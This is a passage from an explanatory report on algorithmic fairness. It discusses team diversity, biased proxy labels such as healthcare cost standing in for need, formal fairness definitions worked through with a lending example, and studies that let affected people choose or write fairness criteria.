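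Their definition of diversity is also unusual. It counts a pair of gay men as diverse, although both have the same sexual orientation. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* would call this a "normic" concept, which measures how far a group departs from the socially dominant one. An "egalitarian" concept looks for an even mixture within the group, and a "representative" one compares the group with a wider population. The argument from different errors depends on team members differing from one another, so an experiment that uses a normic definition does not test it cleanly.

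At most, this experiment suggests that the make-up of a pair affects which features it rejects. Nobody built the loan system, so there were no approvals to compare between groups of applicants.

### What developers say about their own teams

People who work on AI systems are more enthusiastic about diversity than these results suggest. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) is based on 25 professionals' descriptions of their work on four projects at a large software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, another used facial recognition to guide a robot that applies lipstick, and the other two were for an oil company and for education. Most of the professionals gave interviews, and three answered written questions.

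The professionals described six benefits of diversity, including noticing bias, building empathy for users and making fairer decisions. Their best evidence came from specific examples. One said that having a deaf person on a project "completely changed the way we worked", and another said that a deaf colleague had led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the system. A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. Some other remarks stated beliefs, such as that a team without diversity is more likely to build biased systems.

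*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists six warning signs that practitioners associate with unfair systems. The name comes from "code smells", signs of possible trouble in a program, such as duplicated code. Four of the bias smells are technical: training on an oversimplified version of the real world, unbalanced data, unsuitable performance measures and unsystematic testing. The other two are developers being unaware of how users differ and team members being too alike.

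The examples of technical smells are generally more concrete than those about teams. One data scientist warned that a model can be 90% accurate and still misclassify every example of a smaller class. Any engineer can check for this by calculating accuracy for each class. The practitioners quoted on the smell of a uniform team mostly say that such teams are likely to miss things, without describing anything a particular team missed.

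The second article almost certainly draws on the same interviews as the first. Both describe the same four projects and the same five weeks of interviewing in June and July 2024, and their tables of participants match exactly. Some remarks appear in both articles, in slightly different translations and with different participant numbers. The second article adds test documents from one project and observations of two online discussion groups at the company. The two articles are therefore best counted as one study on whether diverse teams notice more bias.

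### Why the interviews and the experiment disagree

The two studies seem to disagree partly because they looked at different things. A deaf developer working on sign language translation has lived experience of the situation the system deals with. The women in Cowgill's experiment shared a protected attribute with half the people whose scores they predicted, a much weaker connection. The deaf developer could also influence the design, and the team working with facial images could change its dataset, but the engineers in the experiment had to use the data they were given.

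Interviewees can easily remember a problem that a colleague caught, but the interviews can't show what would have happened without her, because there was no comparable team that lacked her. A uniform team might have noticed that people with vitiligo were missing when it tested the system, or it might have released a product that failed them. The interviews also omit any biases that the diverse teams never noticed.

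The setting may also have made the professionals more positive. The interviews were not anonymous, and they were discussing whether diversity helps achieve a goal that almost everyone at work would endorse. None of them mentioned conflict in diverse teams, although other studies have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially desirable answers.

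Self-reports can also understate how well a diverse team performed. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* describes research in which socially diverse groups solved problems more accurately than uniform ones but felt less comfortable and less certain of their answers. A team's impression of how well it worked together, good or bad, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its work.

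That research also suggests a benefit that Cowgill's experiment could not have detected, because the benefit depends on conversation and the 400 engineers worked separately. People in a uniform group tend to assume that everyone knows the same things and agrees, so they keep quiet about facts and doubts that the others need to hear. When colleagues look different, they expect to disagree and explain themselves more fully. A mixed team could therefore catch a bad proxy label even if its members knew no more than those of a uniform team.

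*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that the effect of social diversity on team performance ranges from positive to slightly negative. Gender diversity, for instance, helps more in inclusive workplaces where power is shared fairly equally. These meta-analyses concern performance in general, which could mean correct answers or work finished on time. A team could do well on either while building a model that is unfair to one group.

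How a workplace treats new ideas also matters. A study of three decades of American doctoral dissertations found that students from underrepresented groups were more likely than others to produce innovative work, but their contributions were less likely to earn them academic jobs. In a development team, the equivalent would be ignoring an engineer who correctly points out a bias.

The task may also have hidden some of the benefits of diversity. A homework assignment with a fixed dataset and target, graded for accuracy, is fairly close to the routine work in which Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diversity to make little difference. Deciding what a model should predict is a much more open task, so people with different knowledge have more to disagree about.

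## Domain knowledge in choosing what a model predicts and which inputs count

The engineers in Cowgill's experiment received their data and prediction target. In most projects, someone has to choose both before computing a demographic parity ratio or an equal opportunity difference. A dataset rarely contains the facts needed to choose well, such as why one group of patients costs less to treat than another.

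### Spending in place of sickness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, comparing its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

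The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. It also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Cost was a proxy label for need, and the algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor might have found little wrong after checking calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

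The two results are consistent because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but some may have had no transport or been unable to leave a job or a child. Distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices may also have lowered spending.

If a hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on white patients and $800 on Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to 8 units of need for a white patient and 10 for a Black patient. This gap remains even when the cost predictions are perfectly accurate.

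Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
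|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that a better label can improve a fairness measure, but because it comes from past records, it does not show whether more Black patients then got a nurse's help.

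### Who could have foreseen the fault

Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known about the difference in spending for at least two decades, and they cite a book chapter from 1997. Someone who studied access to healthcare could have raised the problem at the first planning meeting.

An expert from another part of the same industry might not have questioned the choice to predict cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Actuaries know a great deal about medical spending, so they would satisfy a guideline that asks for "domain expertise," but their work gives them good reason to treat spending as the thing to predict.

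Doctors could have corrected for the scores, since the hospital asked them to review many of the patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other administrative matters, so the doctors may not be entirely responsible for the result. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment.

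Black patients knew when they had gone without care, but they could hardly object to a proxy label that nobody had told them about. To draw out what they knew, a developer would have had to explain that the score predicted spending, or ask when they had last needed a doctor and not seen one. Asking whether they thought the score was fair would not have been enough.

### What has happened since

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified Optum as the algorithm's seller and reported that the company was working with the researchers to correct it. According to the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped a future version would be better.

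A research centre at the University of Chicago's business school began helping health systems check their algorithms in November 2019. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* reports that the same fault, a badly chosen label, is often the problem. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give several examples from this kind of work in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Clinics, for instance, predict which patients will miss an appointment. They want to know who will choose not to come, but their records show only who did not come, including people whose bus never arrived. A patient who relies on that bus could explain the difference.

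The *Playbook* also describes a case in which medical professionals defined the target. A large medical centre suspected that its emergency triage system was unfair, because it ranked patients partly by the resources they were likely to use. The researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then worked with physicians and data scientists to translate the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes. Checking the existing system against this list showed that it caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients, a gap that a check on resource use could have missed. The *Playbook* describes the better triage algorithm as still in preparation.

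Some developers have caught a bad prediction target before launch. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. It predicted longer stays for people from poorer areas, which would have directed help away from them, and the model was never deployed.

The *Playbook* says that no basic check can reveal a wrong target, and that a person has to say what the algorithm should predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, however, proposes a statistic that can warn of a bad label in advance. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Someone who knew medicine still had to suggest chronic conditions as an alternative label.

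### A better label may still be a proxy

Chronic conditions appear in a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed them. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured what such records miss. They used data on 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor thought it necessary. Among participants with blood results in the diabetes range, 19% had no earlier record of the condition, compared with 62% of those in the anaemia range.

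A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to record a borderline one. But when Jeong and colleagues used models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests.

Jeong and colleagues found that non-white participants with anaemia were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have it recorded within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived. The severity of the anaemia did not explain either difference. Anyone reasoning from the American cost study would probably have expected doctors to overlook anaemia more often in poor and non-white patients. Domain experts can tell a team where a label might fail, but their guess about which group it fails needs checking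 against a better measurement.

A label that is closer to the real aim can still introduce a new bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening, which seems more useful than predicting who will get cancer. The model may rank Black Americans lower because their average life expectancy is shorter, partly because of income and where they live, which leaves them fewer years to gain.

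### Leaving inputs out

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a model every available input can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this, assuming that useless inputs are harmless.

In their example, courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because police there catch a larger share of offences. But the police are also more likely to catch that person's next offence. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise the score of the person in the heavily policed area, whereas a good prediction of crime would lower it.

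Let Y be the true outcome (crime), Y′ the proxy (arrest), X the inputs already in the model and Z the input under consideration. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z given X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z given X)] have opposite signs.

The developer should drop an input if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the proxy but falls as the real outcome rises, or the reverse. When arrests are the proxy for crime, the developer can calculate the input's covariance with arrests but not with crime, because no one has a record of every crime. Someone who understands policing therefore has to judge whether the covariance with crime is positive or negative.

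Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic version of the health-cost data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and selected more Black patients. A team that has to use a poor label can therefore still reduce the damage. The researchers did not test whether experts can reliably guess the sign that the rule requires.

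### When professional knowledge carries the bias

Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with details such as age and sex. For years the standard equations also included race. For the same creatinine level, they gave Black patients a higher estimate, which indicated healthier kidneys.

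Critics said the adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they were and lowered their priority for transplants and specialist care. More generally, critics of using race in medical formulas object that it treats a social category as a biological fact. Many hospitals responded by using the estimate for non-Black patients for everyone.

Coots and colleagues dispute part of this criticism. Researchers had added race to make the estimates match measured kidney function, and the adjusted estimates were largely accurate for both groups. Simply removing race made Black patients look sicker than they probably were, which risked wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Researchers have since developed an equation that replaces race with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and is about equally accurate across groups.

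If bias means a wrong estimate, the hospitals' quick correction was more biased than the original equation. The stronger complaint is that specialists used race as a stand-in for something about the body that a better blood test could measure. An outsider would have been right to ask why race was in the equation, even though the obvious remedy was poor.

An obstetric calculator used race as an input when estimating the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than white women. These estimates matched the recorded outcomes, but they may have led doctors to advise the women differently. A later version without race was about as accurate overall, though its developers did not report its accuracy for each group.

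Professional judgement can also enter a model through its labels. Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, and the *Playbook* warns that they miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved patients. A model that matched the radiologists perfectly would miss the same causes. Here the patients have evidence the radiologists lack, because they know how much their knees hurt.

Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, report that patients may prefer systems that ignore race, while clinicians may consider it necessary for an accurate diagnosis. Including race sometimes matters less than either side expects. Coots and colleagues compared two simple models for deciding whom to screen for diabetes, one with race and one without. The model without race badly misjudged several groups' risk, yet both models gave 94% of people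 the same recommendation, and including race increased the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%. That estimate excludes possible harms from using race, such as stigma.

### Fairness definitions with a gap to fill

A team that has chosen its label and inputs may still need domain knowledge to define fairness. Unlike the demographic parity ratio, three other definitions of fairness are incomplete until someone supplies information about the world.

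Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition that Dwork and her colleagues proposed is

|P(Ŷ = 1 for person i) − P(Ŷ = 1 for person j)| ≤ d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance between two people for the task in question. If d is 0, they must have the same chance of approval. If d is 0.4, their chances may differ by up to 40 percentage points. The formula only enforces whatever distance somebody has chosen, so a prejudiced choice of d produces a prejudiced system that passes the test.

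Causal definitions of fairness require a graph in which points represent variables and arrows show which variables affect others. Kusner and Loftus (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, use the example of work visas. An applicant's country may affect both their religion and the visa decision, and religion may also affect the decision. But the same data could come from a world in which religion has no effect on the decision. The modeller therefore needs experiments or expert knowledge, especially from the social sciences, to decide where the arrows go.

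Once there is a graph, the modeller can test for counterfactual fairness. This requires that

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 given X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 given X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ(a′) is the decision the same person would have received if their protected attribute had been a′ and everything it affects had changed accordingly. Nobody can observe that other life, so some of the assumptions are untestable. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk add that causal methods need more detailed data than statistical ones, which hospitals may not have.

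Kusner and Loftus want developers to work with affected people as well as experts. They point to a statistician who invited people affected by bail decisions to speak at academic conferences. This led to closer collaboration and a joint tutorial, but it does not show that any algorithm became fairer.

Conditional parity needs a list of legitimate explanatory factors, L. It requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in those factors:

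P(Ŷ = 1 given L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given L = l, A = a′) for every l.

If the list is empty, this is ordinary demographic parity. As the list grows, it can explain away almost any gap. If a lender added "has taken maternity leave", it would have few men to compare with the women who had taken it. The Berkeley admissions figures looked unfair overall but fair when compared by department, which in effect put department on the list.

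### Five years' unbroken employment

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the lender. The only factor on its list is five years of unbroken employment. Its model approves 60% of applicants who have it and 20% of those who do not.

| | Approved with unbroken employment | Approved without it | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 of 400 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Women | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

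The demographic parity ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 0.69. There is no gap under conditional parity. The whole difference arises because 80% of the men but only 40% of the women have unbroken employment.

A credit expert can find out whether the factor predicts repayment. Suppose 90% of people with unbroken employment would repay, compared with 70% of the others. The factor is then useful to the lender, but it also hides a gap in approval rates between men and women who would repay. If the model is no better than chance at picking repayers within each employment group, it approves 230 of the 430 men who would repay (53%) and 150 of the 390 women (38%). The equal opportunity difference is 0.15, even though the factor is predictive and conditional parity holds exactly.

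Someone who took a career break to look after a child can explain the gap in her employment record. She may have kept up every payment from savings or a partner's wages, then gone back to her old salary. The input would still group her with people who lost their jobs and could not find another. The credit expert could test her explanation by comparing repayment after different kinds of break, if the lender recorded the reason for each. If it did not, her explanation is a reason to start recording it.

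Her account also matters for the other definitions of fairness. The model gives people without a career break a 60% chance of a loan and people with one a 20% chance, so individual fairness allows this only if the distance between them is at least 0.4. If women take breaks because others expect them to provide childcare, a causal graph would need an arrow from sex to career breaks. A woman who took a break but would have stayed in work as a man would then have a 20% chance of a loan instead of 60%, and the model would fail counterfactual fairness. A break caused by an illness that affects men and women alike would not have this effect.

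Suppose everyone agrees that breaks for childcare make repayment somewhat less likely, and that women take most of these breaks because of how families and employers divide the work. The lender can argue that it is pricing a real risk that it did not create. The applicant can reply that she has already lost pay and promotion by raising a child, and that refusing her a loan penalizes her again. More repayment data or testimony about childcare would not settle this disagreement.

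Predictive value alone does not make a factor legitimate, because sex might predict repayment and a lender may still have no right to use it. Income is linked to social inequality, but few people would want lenders to ignore it, so such a link is not enough to rule a factor out.

Courts have sometimes asked whether a more direct measure was available. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which the *Playbook* cites, the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for its staff. The job required strength, but the prison system used body size as a proxy instead of testing strength, and this excluded women. The case was about hiring, so it does not determine what a lender may do, but the lender could also use more direct measures, such as current income, savings and missed payments. If these predict repayment just as well, it can drop employment history and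 avoid the argument. If they predict it slightly less well, someone has to decide how many extra defaults to accept in order to turn away fewer women who would have repaid. Neither the credit expert's training nor the mother's experience gives them the right to decide that alone.

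## Letting affected people choose fairness criteria and correct decisions

A lender could ask its applicants how many extra defaults it should accept so that it turns away fewer women who would have repaid. Few applicants could answer with a probability formula, so researchers have tried asking easier questions and converting the answers into something a developer can use. Most of this work is about credit, and the participants were mainly members of the public who might apply for a loan one day. The researchers did not seek out people whom a lender had refused.

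| What a person does | What the developer does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Picks a fairness measure after reading explanations of several | Tests the model with that measure |
| Chooses the better of two models, many times over | Works out how much each measure matters to that person |
| Marks single decisions as unfair | Reverses them, adds them to the training data and retrains the model |
| Describes fairness in their own words | Turns the description into a formula or a rule about inputs, then tests the model |

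### Picking a measure

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no AI training to assess a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. Each participant chose the inputs they thought could lead to discrimination, paired each one with a fairness measure, and set the largest gap they would tolerate. They could use any of eight standard measures or describe their own. Sessions lasted almost two hours, and a researcher explained the software.

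The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four thought a fair model was one that judged people on their ability to repay. The researchers excluded these answers because the study was about a model's results, and this view is about what goes into the model. Excluding them kept the analysis coherent, but it also removed people who disagreed with how the researchers had framed the question.

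None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, although it is one of the measures developers use most. Twenty used different measures for different inputs, whereas developers tend to apply one measure to all inputs. Participants also looked beyond protected attributes. Fifteen wanted to check for unfairness linked to whether an applicant had given a telephone number, and 12 were concerned about the number of dependants.

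The most popular measure, chosen in 31 of 128 pairings, was called counterfactual fairness, but it was weaker than the causal definition that Kusner and Loftus use. It requires only that the decision stay the same when one input changes and everything else about the applicant does not. A lender can pass this test for sex by leaving sex out of the model. The lender whose model relies on five years' unbroken employment would pass it while approving 52% of men and 36% of women. Someone who chose the measure to stop women losing out might not expect it to allow that gap.

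Participants set strict limits. They would accept an average gap of 3.2% in equalized odds between foreign workers and other applicants, far less than the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows. But the test data covered only 200 applicants. In a group of 50, two decisions change a rate by four percentage points, so a model could exceed the limit by chance.

Nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand, and ten reordered their priorities during the session. A lender that asked the same questions in a ten-minute online survey would probably get less thoughtful answers.

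### Choosing between models

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, did not explain the measures to participants. They showed 837 American crowdworkers a table of ten job applicants that gave each applicant's race and level of expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and what two invented models had predicted. Participants picked the model they thought was better, then did the same with 19 more pairs.

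To convert these choices into preferences, the researchers assumed that each person scores a model by adding up seven measures, four of accuracy and three of fairness, after multiplying each by a personal weight:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇.

Here x is a model's result on a measure and β is the weight the person gives that measure. The chance of choosing model 1 over model 2 is e^V₁ ÷ (e^V₁ + e^V₂), and a computer looks for the weights that best explain the 20 choices. Someone who kept picking the model that gave Black and White applicants favourable decisions at similar rates, even when it made more mistakes, would have a large weight on demographic parity.

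About 89% of participants fell into two clusters with no clear preference for or against the fairness measures. These clusters differed mainly over which mistakes to avoid. Only the smallest cluster, of 22 people, prioritized demographic parity. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's preferences could drown out small groups like this one.

This study is too limited to show that job seekers don't care about fairness. Almost 95% of the participants had built a machine learning model, 89% were White and all had jobs. Twenty choices are also very few for estimating seven weights, especially when several of the measures tend to rise and fall together. The table measured accuracy against past hiring decisions, so a participant who preferred the model that agreed with employers seemed to value accuracy, even if those employers had discriminated.

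The information people see can also determine which model they choose. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), 24 machine learning practitioners chose between three filters for toxic comments. After seeing each filter's overall accuracy, 88% chose filter A. The researchers then showed them accuracy on comments that mentioned particular minorities, and half chose filter C. Next, participants saw whether each filter classified a sentence differently when a word such as "gay" replaced "white", and 67% chose filter B.

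B scored slightly better than C on both fairness measures across the whole dataset, yet only two of the 24 participants, who all build such systems for a living, chose it at the second stage. A company that wanted the public to approve a particular model could probably do so by choosing what information to show them.

### Marking decisions as unfair

Saying that a decision looks wrong is easier than choosing a fairness measure. In their first study, Taka and colleagues gave 58 people without a background in AI 20 minutes to look through 1,000 loan applications and a model's decision on each. Participants could mark any decision as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave to each input.

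When someone marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed it and added it to the training data, so an unfair refusal became an example of an applicant to approve. They gave this feedback extra weight so that the original 70,000 records wouldn't outweigh it. They retrained the model in three ways, using all the marks, only the "unfair" marks, or all the marks plus the changes to input weights.

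| | Original model | Three retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% to 66.1% |
| Parity ratio: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Parity ratio: marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Parity ratio: age | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference: gender | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Equal opportunity difference: marital status | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Equal opportunity difference: age | 0.39 | 0.38 |

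On average, the parity ratio improved by 2.02% and the equal opportunity difference by 7.01%. These are percentages of the original values, so the absolute changes are smaller. Accuracy fell by up to 2.47%. The researchers also calculated two measures of individual fairness for each retrained model, and four of the six results were worse than before.

Reversing decisions could have produced some of the improvement regardless of which ones people picked. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and someone reverses a random tenth of the decisions in each group. In A, the gains and losses cancel out. In B, 3% of applicants lose an approval and 7% gain one, so the approval rate rises to 34% and the parity ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.68. A model retrained on those decisions would tend to move the same way and lose some accuracy. Taka and colleagues compared their retrained models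 with the original, but not with one retrained on random reversals, so it is hard to tell how much the participants' judgement contributed.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's feedback. Feedback from about a quarter of participants worsened the parity ratio for gender, and in many of these cases it worsened other measures too. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity had no detectable effect on the results, but with 58 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also did not record whether anyone had struggled to get a loan, so they tested only the effect of identity.

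Reversing a decision is a crude way to record an objection because it leaves out the reason. Of the 49 people who changed input weights, 39 changed the weight on car ownership, cutting it by 63% on average. Suppose one of them sees that the model approved a reliable borrower partly because he owns a car, and she marks the decision as unfair. She objects to the use of car ownership, but the model is retrained on his case as an example of a reliable borrower to refuse.

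Taka and colleagues point out that what counts as bad feedback depends on the fairness measure. A developer might want to discard feedback from the quarter of participants who made the parity ratio worse, in case they were careless or malicious. But some of them may have had no interest in equal approval rates, like the 26 people who did not choose demographic parity. Discarding their feedback would mean that the developer, not the participants, chose the measure.

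### When people could see the effects

Participants in the first study could not see how their feedback changed the model. For the second study, Taka and colleagues recruited 66 people and retrained a model each time a participant objected to a decision. Participants then saw the new parity ratio and the average odds difference, which averages two gaps between groups, one in the share of repayers approved and the other in the share of defaulters approved. Anyone who disliked the result could undo the last change.

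Afterwards, the researchers combined everyone's feedback.

| | Original model | Retrained on "unfair" marks | Retrained on marks and input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Parity ratio: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Parity ratio: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The parity ratio improved only for marital status, and only when the researchers ignored the changes to input weights. The average odds difference worsened for gender and age whether or not they included those changes. With the changes included, the parity ratio for gender fell to 0.78, although Taka and colleagues describe the gender results as still fair because the ratio stays above 0.8. The two studies used different training data and started from different baselines, so comparing them can't show whether seeing the effects made people's feedback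 worse.

Many participants cared most about kinds of fairness that the screen did not measure. Before the task, 31 of the 66 said fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 were more concerned that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. The first view fits the test of whether a decision stays the same when one input changes, but the screen did not show that test. Thirty-five participants said they had looked through applications and judged them intuitively, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. The researchers now recommend allowing at least an hour.

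The average odds difference for age also worsened by 13% to 24% in the combined models, although it improved by 5% to 7% on average in the models trained on one person's feedback. Because everyone had seen the applications in the same order, many people judged the same ones, and the combined training data contained repeated examples, some with conflicting labels.

### Writing new criteria

Some participants in the two-hour sessions described their own measures, mostly combinations of existing ones. In a February 2026 study, Luo and colleagues gave 18 people software for writing their own fairness criteria for a credit model. Participants explained what fairness meant to them, learned about eight existing measures, and then built criteria from parts such as groups, predictions and real outcomes. If participants could not express an idea in the software, a researcher helped them structure it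 and wrote the code on the spot.

They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used an existing measure unchanged, eight combined several, and six were new formulas for judging the model's results. The other 18 were about procedure, meaning how the model should use its inputs.

One participant wanted a model to pass only if changing an applicant's gender never changed the prediction and men and women also had equal chances of a good rating. The lender that relies on unbroken employment would meet the first condition but not the second.

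Some of the other criteria would not do what their inventors probably intended. Three people used the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects:

good borrowers rejected ÷ all good borrowers.

This protects qualified applicants as a whole, but it doesn't compare groups. A model that wrongly rejected 5% of good borrowers would get the same result whether its mistakes were spread evenly across groups or all fell on recent immigrants.

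Ten of the 18 procedural criteria banned certain inputs, but other inputs can carry the same information. Others were about the model's weights. One participant wanted credit history to count more than any other input, and gender and age not to count at all. The study used a simple model whose weights anybody could read, but even there, a weight depends on the input's units. Recording savings in thousands of euros instead of euros makes the weight on savings 1,000 times larger. In a more complex model, no single number shows how much an input counts, so a developer would need extra software to estimate it.

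The participants understood the subject well, averaging 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness afterwards. But each session took about 95 minutes of a researcher's time, and the researcher's help could have influenced the final formula. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by having participants confirm each formula.

Only a few of the criteria came from lived experience. Thirteen of the 18 participants imagined what other people might face, often drawing on common knowledge about discrimination against women or older people. Five thought about their own disadvantages, including one who said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason". In Dong and colleagues' experiment, people who didn't claim benefits misjudged what claimants wanted, which is a reason to be careful with the imagined concerns.

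The study evaluated the model, but nobody retrained it to meet the criteria. A lender that tried might find that it couldn't meet one person's criteria without violating another's.

### Settling disagreements

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a way to handle such conflicts. Each party scores every combination of decision and outcome from 0 to 1. A bank might give 1 to a full loan that the borrower repays and 0 to one that the borrower doesn't. The system predicts how likely each outcome is, calculates each party's expected score for each decision, and applies a rule for compromise.

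With invented scores for one applicant, the choice of rule changes the decision.

| | Bank's expected score | Applicant's expected score | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A rule that maximises the total grants the full loan. Vineis and colleagues tried five compromise rules, and the one that does the best it can for whichever party comes off worse offers the smaller loan. Their software picks the rule that performs best on a set of measures, but whoever runs it chooses and weights those measures. If the lender runs it, applicants influence the scores, but the lender still controls how to combine them.

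In tests on loan data, the compromise rules generally did better on fairness than a system that only predicted outcomes, though they were often less accurate. But the researchers made up the preferences of the bank, the applicants and a regulator. They also assumed that everyone reports their preferences honestly, when a real applicant would have good reason to give refusal a score of 0 and every loan a score of 1.

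### Principles from a thousand Americans

A chatbot makes no approvals or refusals that people could mark as unfair, so Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for general principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to implement through the chatbot's training, which left 275.

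Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then ranked each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

They kept statements scoring at least about 0.723. Support from 90% of one group and 80% of the other gives 0.72, which just misses.

Huang and colleagues chose this formula to protect small groups from the majority, but it only protects people who vote alike on many statements. Suppose disabled people make up a tenth of each of two groups, and they all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the statement still becomes a principle.

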